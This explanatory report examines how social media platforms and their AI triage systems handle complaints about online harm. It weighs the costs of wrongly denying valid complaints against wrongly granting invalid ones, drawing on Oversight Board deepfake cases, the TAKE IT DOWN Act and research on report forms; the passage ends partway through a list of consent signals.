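# Asymmetric error costs when AI systems triage complaints about online harm

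## How a complaint is handled, and the two ways to get it wrong

A complaint is a request for a social media platform to act against a post or account that causes harm. It can be an ordinary abuse report or a formal takedown request under a law. The reporter is the person who complains, and the poster is the person whose content or account the complaint is about. On the largest platforms, people no longer read every complaint, and software does much of the triage. It sorts complaints into those to grant, those to deny and those to send to a human reviewer, and it sets the order of review. Passing a case from the software to a person is called escalation.

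Triage can fail in two ways. In a false denial, the platform rejects, ignores or closes a valid complaint, and the victim stays exposed. In a false approval, the platform grants a complaint about content or an account that broke no rule, and a blameless poster suffers the consequences. The two errors rarely do equal harm. Which is worse depends on the harm alleged and the action taken, so a system that makes the fewest errors may not do the least harm.

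### One complaint, stage by stage

A complaint usually passes through a report form, automatic scoring, a priority ranking, a decision by software or a person, a notice to both sides and, if someone contests the outcome, an appeal. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision of 23 June 2026, describes a complaint about an Instagram video that reached an appeal before any person at Meta reviewed it. The Board is an independent body that can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts.

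In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a form-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. One person who later reported the video said it was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, and the poster had kept making sexualized content with her image. Meta's software picked out the post the next day, before anyone complained, in a scan for content that may harm individuals, especially content likely to spread fast. It did not rank the video high enough for human review.

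A few days later two users reported the video for pornography. The category a reporter picks is one of the few things a platform learns from a complaint, and "pornography" did not convey that the video imitated a real woman without her consent, which was what made it harmful. Meta had a specialised form with an option for deepfake intimate imagery, but only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Experts the Board consulted said that generic categories such as nudity or harassment often lead to inconsistent outcomes. The Board asked Meta to add AI-generated sexualized impersonation to its ordinary forms worldwide. Three months later, Meta was still assessing whether that was feasible, according to its *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026).

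Software sorts reports once they are submitted. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes automation that routes content to reviewers with the right subject knowledge and language, then ranks it. Meta (2024) says the ranking depends on how severe the potential harm is, how quickly the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, but Meta objected that too many of those reports were minor or plainly unfounded. A report therefore no longer guarantees a place in the queue, because it is ranked against everything the detection software has found.

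Some complaints never reach the queue. Meta's systems may remove content themselves when they are nearly certain it is a violation, while less certain cases go into the ranking for human reviewers, according to the company's *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta also uses large language models to take items out of review queues when it is sure that nothing is wrong with them, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

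A complaint can also expire before anyone reviews it. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta's Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* concerns an earlier case, from 2024, about an explicit AI-generated image resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported the image as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it without any finding about the image. The user's appeal also closed automatically.

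After a decision, the platform should tell the reporter the outcome and tell the poster about any restriction and the reason for it. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on platforms' duties, requires platforms to notify reporters promptly and explain how they can contest the result. Without that notice, reporters have little to appeal against. KPMG compared the audits that the act requires and found that this notification duty drew more negative opinions than any other, with 43% of the 2024/2025 audit reports giving one.

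One of the two people who reported the Instagram video appealed. Meta's system again did not prioritize the post for human review, and the user then appealed to the Board. Meta's subject experts looked at the video only after that. They decided it broke no rule and left it up, but limited it to adults.

So a human reviewer might well have denied the complaint too, if it had reached one earlier. The reason is Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or AI-generated sexual images of a person shared without consent. The rule has three conditions: the imagery is non-commercial and from a private setting, the person is nearly nude or in a sexual pose or act, and some signal indicates a lack of consent. Meta said that it had no indication the woman was a real person, because she had not reported the video herself, and that the post would have broken the rule if she had.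 The Oversight Board held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default, found that the post met all three conditions and ordered its removal.

In a second case, the person depicted did complain, but Meta did not remove the video. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a decision of September 2026, concerns a fake Facebook video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. The councillor and another user reported it as bullying and harassment, and both appealed. No person reviewed the post at either stage, and Meta again left the video up when the Board raised the case. A majority of the Board ordered its removal as hate speech against refugees. The Board found no violation on the ground the two users had reported, bullying and harassment. A complaint can therefore be valid for a reason the complainant never gave, and a system that checks only the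 reported category would miss it.

The Board chooses which appeals it hears, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often complaints go unread. But they show that content can go through detection, a report and an appeal without human review, even when the victim reports it.

### Who bears each error

Crossing the truth about a complaint with the platform's decision gives four outcomes.

| | Platform grants the complaint | Platform denies the complaint |
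|---|---|---|
| **Valid complaint** | Correct: the harmful content comes down | False denial: the person the content targets bears the harm |
| **Invalid complaint** | False approval: the poster loses content or an account, and the audience loses permitted speech | Correct: the permitted content stays up |

The person harmed by a false denial may not be the one who complained. In the Instagram case, a friend complained, and the woman in the video had left the platform. It also isn't always clear which row of the table a complaint belongs in. Meta's experts put this one in the bottom row, while the Board put it in the top. Restricting the video to adults doesn't fit neatly into the table either. The Board considered this inadequate because the harm comes from people viewing and sharing such a video, which adults could still do.

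The underlying dispute between Meta and the Board is about how serious each error is. Meta was worried about false approvals. It objected that treating AI generation as a sign of non-consent could remove images that people share willingly, including images that the person depicted shares in an affirming way. The Board had already conceded in its 2024 decision that such a presumption would occasionally remove a consensual image, and it accepted that loss because the harm to victims is so severe. A cost ratio can express this kind of judgement as a number. It is the cost of one false denial divided by the cost of one false approval, for a given harm and action.

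A complaint that nobody opens belongs in the "denies" column, because the effect on the woman in the video is the same as if a reviewer had rejected it. The video stays up. A ranked queue can leave complaints unopened without anyone intending it. Suppose 1,000 complaints arrive each day, reviewers can read 200, and software ranks the new arrivals together with the leftovers every morning. A complaint ranked in the middle may never be read, because more urgent ones keep arriving. If the platform counts only explicit rejections as denials, its error figures will omit such complaints.

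Delay causes some of the same harm. The Instagram video went up in September 2025. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), the Board selected the case on 12 February 2026 and decided it on 23 June, after which Meta had seven days to comply. The complaint succeeded, but adults could still watch the video for about nine months. For NCII, where the Board wrote that a delay in removal "can be catastrophic," legislators use much shorter periods. The Board cites 48 hours after notification in the United States, 48 hours in the United Kingdom and 24 hours after a complaint in India.

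Appeals complicate the table, because either side can bring one. When a reporter appeals, a wrong rejection still leaves the victim exposed. But when a poster appeals to have the platform's action undone, a wrong rejection keeps a blameless person under punishment, while wrongly granting the appeal puts harmful content back in front of the victim. An instruction such as "when in doubt, grant the request" would therefore protect victims at the report stage but expose them when a poster appeals.

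Errors against posters are common enough to matter. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal channels under the Digital Services Act, or about 50 million decisions. The 30% figure can't be used as the error rate for all decisions, because people tend to appeal when they feel wronged.

### Scores and base rates

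The software that sorts complaints typically gives each one a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the content breaks a rule. Calibration is how closely these scores match the actual rate of violations. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 cases that score 0.8 are violations and about 20 are not, but the platform cannot tell from the score which are which. The platform also sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. With a threshold of 0.8, the system takes no action on a post that scores 0.6, even though most posts with that score break a rule.

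How far anyone can trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of complaints in a queue that are valid. Violations are rare among everything people see on a platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts violating adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.09% to 0.11% of views on Instagram in the last quarter of 2025. Violations are much more common among complaints, because a person has already looked at the content and objected. Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024) reports that TikTok acted on about 29% of 144,000 reports of illegal content in the first half of 2024. That share only approximates the base rate, since TikTok will have granted some invalid reports and denied some valid ones.

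A hypothetical system illustrates the effect. It fails to flag 10% of violations (its miss rate) and wrongly flags 5% of permitted items (its false-alarm rate). It first screens a complaint queue in which 29% of items are violations, and then a general stream of posts in which 0.1% are.

| | Complaint queue | General stream |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations among them | 290 | 100 |
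| Violations the system flags | 261 | 90 |
| Permitted items the system flags | about 36 | about 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 88% | about 2% |

The software is identical in both columns. In the complaint queue, a platform could act on its flags and usually be right, but in the general stream it would punish about 55 innocent posters for every violation it caught. An accuracy figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to another, and scores that fit posts found by detection software can be misleading for reported posts.

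### How far AI has replaced human review

Platforms have used automated moderation for years, but in 2026 large language models began to take over judgements that Meta used to leave to people. In March the company announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its reviewers (Meta, 2026). People would still make the gravest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology has consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests. Meta also uses AI at the intake stage, where its new support assistant can file a user's report of a scam, an impersonation or other problematic content.

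The change seems to have moved faster than that announcement suggested. On 25 June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the report and adds that Meta plans for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), presents this as a 90% cut in staff, which goes well beyond the report. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figures to four people with knowledge of the matter and notes that human reviewers usually still handle users' appeals, though the Instagram case shows that there are exceptions. The review requests cover advertisements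 as well as posts, so the share of complaints handled by AI may not be half.

Staff numbers are consistent with this. Social Media Today reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell by nearly a quarter, from about 7,700 in its March report to about 5,900 in the next. In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that some teams had lost about half their people. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaint that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that affected users have limited ways to appeal. Meta replied that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do and that users can still contest decisions.

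TikTok publishes higher figures, but they mostly measure detection rather than the handling of complaints. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, and Drecksler (2026) reports that automated systems took down 94.1% of them with no human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. In a report on its enforcement against hate speech, TikTok said that it removed 96.3% of the content it took down for breaking its rules before any user reported it. According to Social Media Today's summary of the same report, TikTok reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. It is unclear from this wording whether a person or a model does the reviewing.

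A smaller company, at least, can choose not to automate on this scale. On its *Digital Services Act* page, which covers the blogging platform Tumblr, Automattic promises that a person will review every report and every appeal against a moderation decision. The company uses automated tools to detect prohibited content and spam, but it said in its figures for the second half of 2025 that it had never used automation to process notices of illegal content.

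## Estimating what each error costs, and to whom

A cost ratio requires an estimate of the cost of each error, and neither has a market price. Writing the estimates down at least lets other people dispute them. A platform that never does so still has a ratio, because the certainty its software needs before acting implies how the company weighs the two errors.

### A procedure for pricing errors

Pricing starts with one harm and one action, such as an intimate image and the removal of a post. The estimator then asks four things about each error: how badly it hurts each person, how many people it hurts, how much damage remains after someone corrects it, and how fast the damage grows until then. A simple formula combines the answers:

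Cost of an error = people affected × (lasting harm + harm per day × days until correction)

The cost estimate accounts for severity in both kinds of harm and for reversibility in the lasting harm. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because it cancels when we divide one cost by the other. We define one point as the harm to a poster from losing an ordinary, permitted post for a day.

Suppose a platform wrongly refuses a woman's complaint about an intimate image and corrects the mistake after ten days. She suffers 24 points of harm for each day the image is up, plus 60 points of lasting harm because strangers have saved copies, for a total of 240 + 60 = 300. If the platform instead removes a permitted photo and restores it on appeal after ten days, the poster suffers 10 points of harm, so the cost ratio is 30. These numbers are invented, and only the method applies to a real system.

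If the poster cannot appeal and the photo stays down for 100 days, the false approval costs 100 points and the ratio falls to 3, although the victim's harm is unchanged. The cost ratio therefore depends partly on how quickly the platform corrects its mistakes.

The formula simplifies by assuming that harm grows at a steady rate. In RAINN's *Take It Down Is Now Law*, the president of RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, says survivors have seen their images spread "in minutes." If most copying happens that early, a removal two days later prevents little of it. Other harm builds slowly. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, drawing on its author's research into AI-generated abuse imagery, reports that victims fear the images will appear whenever someone looks them up, including employers and romantic partners. Removal after a month still helps with that. Both patterns probably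 hold for intimate images, so the formula should use a higher rate for the first hours than for later days, but late removal is still worthwhile.

The number of views is also an unreliable guide to how many people an error harms. A thousand views of an intimate image mostly deepen the harm to one person, while a fraudulent advertisement seen a thousand times may have many victims. Wrongly removing a news account's post harms its readers as well as the account's owner.

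### Each action has its own cost

The same complaint can lead a platform to hide a post, ban an account or report someone to the police. If the complaint is invalid, these actions do very different amounts of damage. The platform can restore a hidden post the next day with little harm done, unless the post concerned something urgent such as a protest or an election. A banned user may lose contacts, stored photographs and income. A police report starts a process that the platform cannot reverse.

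Kashmir Hill described a case involving all three actions in The New York Times in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a medical consultation. Google flagged the images as child abuse, disabled his account and reported him. He lost his email, years of photographs and his phone number, which Google also supplied. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. Blocking the photographs alone would have done him very little harm. Most of the harm came from disabling his account and reporting him.

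The harm from a false denial also depends on which action the platform denied. Once a platform has hidden an intimate image, banning the poster protects the victim only from later uploads, which may never happen. An estimator who assigns the full harm of the image to both decisions counts it twice and overstates the value of bans.

### Illustrative cost ratios

The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of complaint. Each figure is the cost of wrongly withholding the action divided by the cost of wrongly taking it, so a figure above 1 means that withholding it is the worse error. The first entry, roughly 80, comes from the example above, where leaving the image up for one day costs 60 + 24 = 84 points and hiding a permitted post costs 1 point. The other entries are judgements, and every figure is illustrative.

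| Harm alleged | Hide the post for a day | Ban the account | Report to the police | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 80 | 2 | 0.5 | Copies last, but a ban only prevents later uploads |
| Threats of violence | 40 | 2 | 1 | A real threat can end in injury, while jokes and quotations can resemble threats |
| Insults | 0.5 | 0.02 | Not used | One insult usually does limited harm, and wrongly hidden posts include criticism |
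| Scams | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | One account can defraud many people, but a banned business may lose its income |
| Alleged child exploitation | 200 | 4 | 2 | A child may be in continuing danger, and a false accusation can be ruinous |

Some research supports the high figure for intimate images. In a 2017 study based on interviews with 18 women whose images others had shared without consent, Samantha Bates reported post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts among them. The National Network to End Domestic Violence's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* adds damage to reputation and threats to employment, housing and safety, and argues that delays in removal amplify all of these. One in twelve participants in a 2019 study reported having been a victim, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. This evidence supports a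 high severity, but it doesn't show how much harm each additional hour causes, which is the figure a deadline depends on.

Evidence on wrongly accused people is thinner and consists largely of individual cases like the father's. This matters because the ratios in the middle columns are close to 1, so a moderate mistake in an estimate can change which error is safer. If the estimate for hiding an intimate image is four times too high, the true ratio is still 20 and hiding remains the safer error. If the estimate for banning the account is four times too high, the true ratio is 0.5 and not banning becomes the safer error. A platform with a limited research budget would therefore learn more from studying people it has banned than from refining the estimates in the first column.

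The table also rates the harm from errors separately for each complaint, which fails for coordinated abuse. Five hundred insults aimed at one person in an evening are a different harm from one insult. A system that gave each post a ratio of 0.5 might leave all 500 up.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

In 2025 the U.S. Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) and requires platforms to remove it on request. The platforms' duty took effect on 19 May 2026. It applies to public sites and apps that mainly host users' content and to sites that regularly publish NCII, but not to email or broadband providers.

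A removal request must be in writing and contain four things:

- the signature, physical or electronic, of the person depicted or someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform judge this
- contact details

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. NNEDV objects that reporters need not supply a web address, which is true, but the request must still allow the platform to locate the image.

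The Instagram report described earlier would probably have fallen outside the Act because a friend filed it, apparently without authorisation, and the video showed underwear. Techdirt notes that lingerie and bikini pictures technically don't meet the Act's definition of intimate imagery.

The Act shields platforms from any claim over a good-faith removal if the facts made it "apparent" that the image was published unlawfully, even when the image turns out to be lawful. It contains no equivalent shield for good-faith refusals. But it penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply," which leaves some room to refuse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, also seems to expect refusals, since its guide for businesses advises platforms to tell people that they removed the content "or if not, why."

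The Act gives posters no counter-notice process. It doesn't require platforms to tell them about a removal, hear their appeal or restore a lawful image, and it sets no penalty for a false request. US copyright law has both a counter-notice process and liability for knowing misrepresentation. Platforms can still offer notice and appeals voluntarily, and *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, recommends notifying the poster as well as the requester of the decision.

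The Act's criminal provisions for images of adults exclude anything that is a matter of public concern, or that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. Its removal provisions don't repeat those exclusions. A journalist who posts a newsworthy intimate photograph on a social network may therefore commit no crime, but the person depicted can still send a removal request that meets every formal requirement.

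### What the platform pays

The costs discussed so far are social costs, which fall on victims, posters and audiences. A platform's private cost is what it loses through fines, lawsuits, staff time and lost business. The Act raised the private cost of a false denial to as much as $53,088 per violation and left that of a false approval close to zero.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a removal request has a one in five chance of being valid, and the FTC penalises one wrongful refusal in a thousand. Refusing costs the company 0.2 × 0.001 × $53,088, or about $11 in expected penalties. Removing the post might cost 50 cents in lost advertising and support time. The company saves money by removing it, even though four out of five such removals would take down a permitted post.

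By the earlier figures, removal might also be the better choice for society. Refusal has an expected social harm of 0.2 × 300 = 60 points, while removal has 0.8 × 10 = 8 points if posters can appeal. Without appeals, the figure for removal rises to 0.8 × 100 = 80 points, which makes refusal the less harmful choice. The company's own calculation barely changes between the two situations, so it has little financial reason to offer an appeal, or to notice that the lack of one has made its removals harmful.

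In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells companies that the Act's good-faith protection "supports prompt action in close cases" and that they should take it into account when they design review standards. This is sound advice to a client, but it covers only the client's costs.

Before the Act, platforms' incentives could be just as far out of line with the harm to society, but towards removing too little. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a test in which X removed all 25 AI-generated nude images that researchers reported under copyright law and none of the 25 they reported under its own nudity policy. A penalty can correct that kind of neglect, but it won't necessarily match the harm. Since the Act doesn't penalise wrongful removals, a platform that minimises its own costs will make too many of them.

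### Enforcement so far, and other deadlines

The penalty's effect on companies' behaviour depends on how likely they think they are to face it. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies before the deadline, including Meta, TikTok and X, and opened a website for complaints about platforms on 19 May. It then warned 12 "nudify" websites, which produce fake nude images, that they faced legal action unless they complied immediately, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). Orrick notes that the warnings were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law.

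The FTC also announced in May that it was "actively monitoring compliance" and investigating violations. On 23 September it was still inviting complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No penalty against a platform appears in these notices. Criminal enforcement against the people who publish the images has gone further. By mid-June prosecutors had secured a first conviction and a warrant to seize two domains, according to WilmerHale.

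The United Kingdom has also set 48 hours as the outer limit for removing non-consensual intimate images. Platforms must remove them sooner if that is reasonably practical, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The potential penalties are much heavier than in the United States. UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non-consensual images* (2026) reports that ministers announced fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) reports that people who fail to comply can be held personally criminally liable.

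The UK act became law on 29 April 2026, but the duty did not necessarily come into force then. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* said that services "will be subject" to it. In September the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images. That warning was about stopping the images from spreading, not about answering individual reports on time.

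In February 2026, India's government cut the time limit for removing intimate images from 24 hours, the figure the Oversight Board cited, to two hours.

Some victims' representatives want other countries to shorten their time limits too. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who represented a well-known British victim, asked why the UK limit was "48 hours and not 24 or even 12," according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. If harm grows by 24 points a day, as in the worked example, cutting the limit from 48 hours to two spares a victim up to 46 points of harm, and more if it prevents copying. A wrongful removal does 10 points of harm if the poster can appeal and 100 if not. The shorter limit is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 4.6 extra wrongful removals for each valid request, or fewer than 0.46 where posters can't appeal. A country that sets a very short deadline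 therefore has more reason to insist on appeals.

### The dispute over which error should weigh more

The Act's supporters and critics largely agree that NCII does grave harm. A coalition letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) called NCII "profoundly harmful" while urging senators to change the bill. The two sides disagree about how many removal requests will be false and how much harm each false request does.

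Survivors' advocates focus on the experience of reporting, which NNEDV describes as a long and often fruitless process that many survivors repeat on platform after platform. A fixed deadline gives survivors something to enforce, and they can now report a platform's inaction to the FTC. RAINN's *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) asks companies to treat compliance as "a floor, not a ceiling."

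The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replies that 48 states already criminalise distributing NCII and that Congress should have enforced and improved existing law. But a prosecution can take months, and the image may stay online throughout. NNEDV also values a single federal process because it spares survivors from having to work through differing state laws.

EFF's stronger objection is that small sites will have to comply too quickly to investigate claims, so satire, journalism and political speech will come down. EFF calls the law a "one-way censorship ratchet" because it pushes platforms only towards removal. It also expects platforms to rely on automated filters to catch duplicates, and these often flag lawful material.

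A longer deadline wouldn't help a moderator judge consent, which isn't visible in a picture. Techdirt's author, otherwise a critic of the Act, accepts that a request from the victim may be the only way for a platform to know that an image is NCII. But a few more hours would help a moderator check whether the picture is intimate at all, or whether the requester is the person in it. The first check would often show that satire or news reporting isn't intimate, so a platform could screen out many of the abuses EFF fears without questioning a victim about consent.

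In support of the Act, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!* also argues that the procedure resembles copyright takedown, "which means we already know it works." The X experiment supports that claim as it applies to speed. But the comparison helps the critics on accuracy, because EFF argues that people have widely abused copyright takedowns to censor lawful speech, even with protections that the new Act lacks.

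Victims' groups don't all support the takedown provision. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against NCII, called it "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counter-productive for victims, Gizmodo reports. NNEDV supports the law's aim but fears that many vague or malicious complaints will strain moderation systems. This makes it harder to estimate the harm from each error separately. False complaints take up reviewers' time, so valid ones wait longer, and a platform that makes false complaints easy can end up with more false denials. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* adds that abusive requests endanger both the Act itself and lawful sexual expression.

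Wrongful removals may also be concentrated in particular groups. Techdirt's author expects queer and trans people and sex workers to suffer most, and notes that President Trump vowed to use the law against unflattering speech about himself. An average cost per wrongful removal would hide that concentration, so a platform could estimate the cost separately for the groups most exposed to malicious requests.

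No one outside the platforms knows how common false requests are, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish figures. A Techdirt article asked them to report, by the end of 2026, how many requests they receive, what share they reject and how many removals they later reverse. Those numbers would settle much of the factual disagreement.

Until then, the case for removing an intimate image first and checking afterwards is strong, because the platform can restore a permitted post but can't undo a victim's loss of privacy. The critics are most persuasive about what happens after removal. Letting posters appeal would reduce the harm of wrongful removals without delaying rightful ones. The copyright counter-notice would be a poor model for this, because a copyright owner who receives one generally has to go to court to keep the material down, and few victims of intimate abuse could do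 that. A second review by the platform would avoid the problem.

### Whether every harm has a price

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that the volume of online speech makes mistakes unavoidable, however good the rules or the reviewers are. For her, the useful questions are therefore what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error a platform should prefer. She contrasted this with an older approach, "posts-as-trumps," which focuses on the speech interest in each post. In her account, platforms have moved towards balancing speech against other interests across the whole system.

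If Douek is right, a single terrible mistake is weak evidence that a platform chose badly. The same threshold may have prevented many worse mistakes, so a critic has to show that another setting would have done less harm overall. Her argument also means that a company can't excuse a pattern of errors by calling each one an accident, because it chose the settings that made the pattern likely.

One objection is that some harms should not be traded off against others. In the worked example, a false denial counts for 300 points and a wrongly removed photo for 10, so thirty-one people who each lose a holiday photo for ten days together outweigh one woman whose intimate image stays up for the same time. Many people would reject that trade whatever the numbers were, because they think small inconveniences to many people can't justify abandoning one person to serious abuse. The objection also applies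 to posters, since someone might hold that no gain in overall safety justifies reporting a person to the police on weak evidence.

Refusing to weigh one error against another leads to strange results if taken literally. If a false denial counts as infinitely bad, the platform must grant every complaint that has any chance of being valid, and anyone can get any post removed by alleging the right harm. Two absolute protections can also conflict. If software wrongly suspects a parent of abusing a child, the platform can't give absolute priority to both protecting children and protecting people from false accusations. And reviewers' time is limited, so opening one urgent complaint first leaves another waiting.

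The objection works better as a limit on what a platform may do than as an infinite cost. A company could always hide an alleged image of child abuse while a person checks it, never ban or report anyone on a software score alone, and use cost ratios only for the remaining choices. It could also refuse to count its own advertising revenue as a reason to leave a victim exposed. US law already sets a limit of this kind by requiring platforms to promptly report apparent child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it. But platforms must still judge how likely abuse is to decide whether material is "apparent", and Google judged that the San Francisco father's photographs met that description.

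## Taking in complaints and telling genuine ones from false ones

A platform can carefully weigh the harm each kind of error does and still make many errors, because it knows little about a complaint when it arrives. It has the reported content, the category the reporter chose and anything the reporter wrote. It can look up the age of the reporter's account and how many of its past reports moderators upheld. It may also learn how the reporter knows the person depicted, but usually it has only the reporter's word for that.

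A complaint may be the only evidence moderators have about private messages, because they can't read conversations on an encrypted service unless someone in the conversation passes them on. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed 13 current or former employees of online services about safety work at those services. They mostly considered user reports the best way to detect abuse, with child abuse imagery the main exception. But the services' reporting tools didn't cover every kind of abuse that users might encounter.

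### Valid complaints that never arrive

Das NETTZ, a German organisation that works against online hate, asked 2,040 social media users to report posts through simulated versions of the report forms on Meta's platforms, TikTok and X (*Between Click and Consequence*, 2025). The posts contained insults, threats or racist abuse that courts had already found criminal, so every complaint was valid. Only 73% of the users picked a suitable category. The figure was 61% on Meta's forms, 75% on TikTok's and 82% on X's.

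In the EU, people reporting content also have to choose between two routes. Reporting it as illegal gives them the Digital Services Act's rights to notice and appeal, but reporting it under the platform's own rules may not. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) argues that platforms steer people towards the weaker route. HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse in Germany, counted five clicks to report a threat on Facebook under the platform's rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. Categories such as "bullying or harassment" sound like offences, so people choose them without realising they may be giving up those rights. In the Das NETTZ test, 11% of users reported content as illegal on X, 9% on Meta's platforms and 2% on TikTok.

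People who found the legal route abandoned 27% of their reports, compared with 4% on the ordinary route. The 27% is a rough figure because it comes from only about 150 people, who chose the route themselves. The rate may be higher on real forms, since the simulation didn't ask for personal details. HateAid found that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all demanded the reporter's full name, which the law doesn't require.

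If about 27% of people who start a valid complaint on the legal route give up, the form can do more damage than the classifier behind it. Out of 1,000 people who start, 270 would never file. If the classifier wrongly rejected 10% of the remaining 730 complaints, it would turn away 73 people, so the form would leave nearly four times as many victims without help. The platform's error figures would not include the 270, because they never filed a complaint.

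Requiring a login also excludes people without an account. The woman in the Instagram video had closed hers, and others may learn that an image of them is on a site they have never used. In its letter to companies about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the FTC asked them to consider giving people without an account an easy way to file a request. It also suggested letting people start a request directly from the image, and asked platforms to give each request a number so that the victim can track it.

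Some complaint forms require proof that a victim can't supply. The *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) from e-Enfance, a French child-protection charity, describes how the requirements vary between platforms, and sometimes within one. A form may require the poster's username or account number, screenshots, links or a combination of these. e-Enfance employs legal advisers who can work out what each platform requires, but a teenager who has heard from a classmate about a post in a closed group may have nothing to enter.

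Screenshots may not be convincing evidence, because a malicious reporter can forge a conversation by copying someone's username and profile picture, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*. They propose that reporters forward the original message through the platform, which could then confirm that it is real. This would also help honest reporters, because moderators would no longer have to take their screenshots on trust. Voice chats and disappearing messages are harder to verify, because there may be nothing left to forward by the time someone complains.

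Victims of intimate-image abuse have further reasons to give up. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in several countries, found that embarrassment and helplessness keep people from reporting. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) cites an earlier test in which volunteers ran into obstacles when they tried to report non-consensual pornography, even though they had none of the distress of a real victim.

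Demanding forms are meant to discourage false complaints and give reviewers more to work with. A few people Das NETTZ interviewed thought that writing an explanation would make the platform take them more seriously. But having to declare that everything was accurate put off one honest participant, who said, "I'd immediately be afraid of doing something wrong." Someone who intends to lie will tick the box anyway. At the cost ratio of 30 from the earlier example of an intimate image, a requirement is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 30 false approvals for each valid complaint it stops. Few requirements are likely to meet that standard for intimate images, though some might for insults.

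Regulators have begun to treat form design as a legal matter. Under the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated 30 November 2026, Meta has four months to make changes that are now legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the changes. Users will reach the legal form within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will fill in the link and the name of anyone who has logged in. People reporting content will choose from common categories instead of explaining the law, and Meta will drop prompts that urge them to consult a lawyer first. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* had described such obstacles as "sludge," meaning steps that wear people down until they give up.

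Making the legal route easier to find might not have been enough. X offers it at the start, and the simulated version of X's form had the highest use of that route but also the highest share of abandoned reports overall. People who find a difficult form sooner may just give up sooner, so it matters that Meta also has to simplify the form. The commitments cover users in the EU, so victims elsewhere won't benefit unless Meta extends them voluntarily.

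### Consent as the hard case

A photograph that a woman posts herself and the same photograph posted by a former partner can be identical in every pixel. Meta therefore looks outside the image for signs that consent is missing, and the Oversight Board lists those that its policy accepts:

- a vengeful context, such as a caption or page title
- an independent source, such as police records, media reports or a representative of the survivor
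- a report from the person depicted, or from someone with the same name

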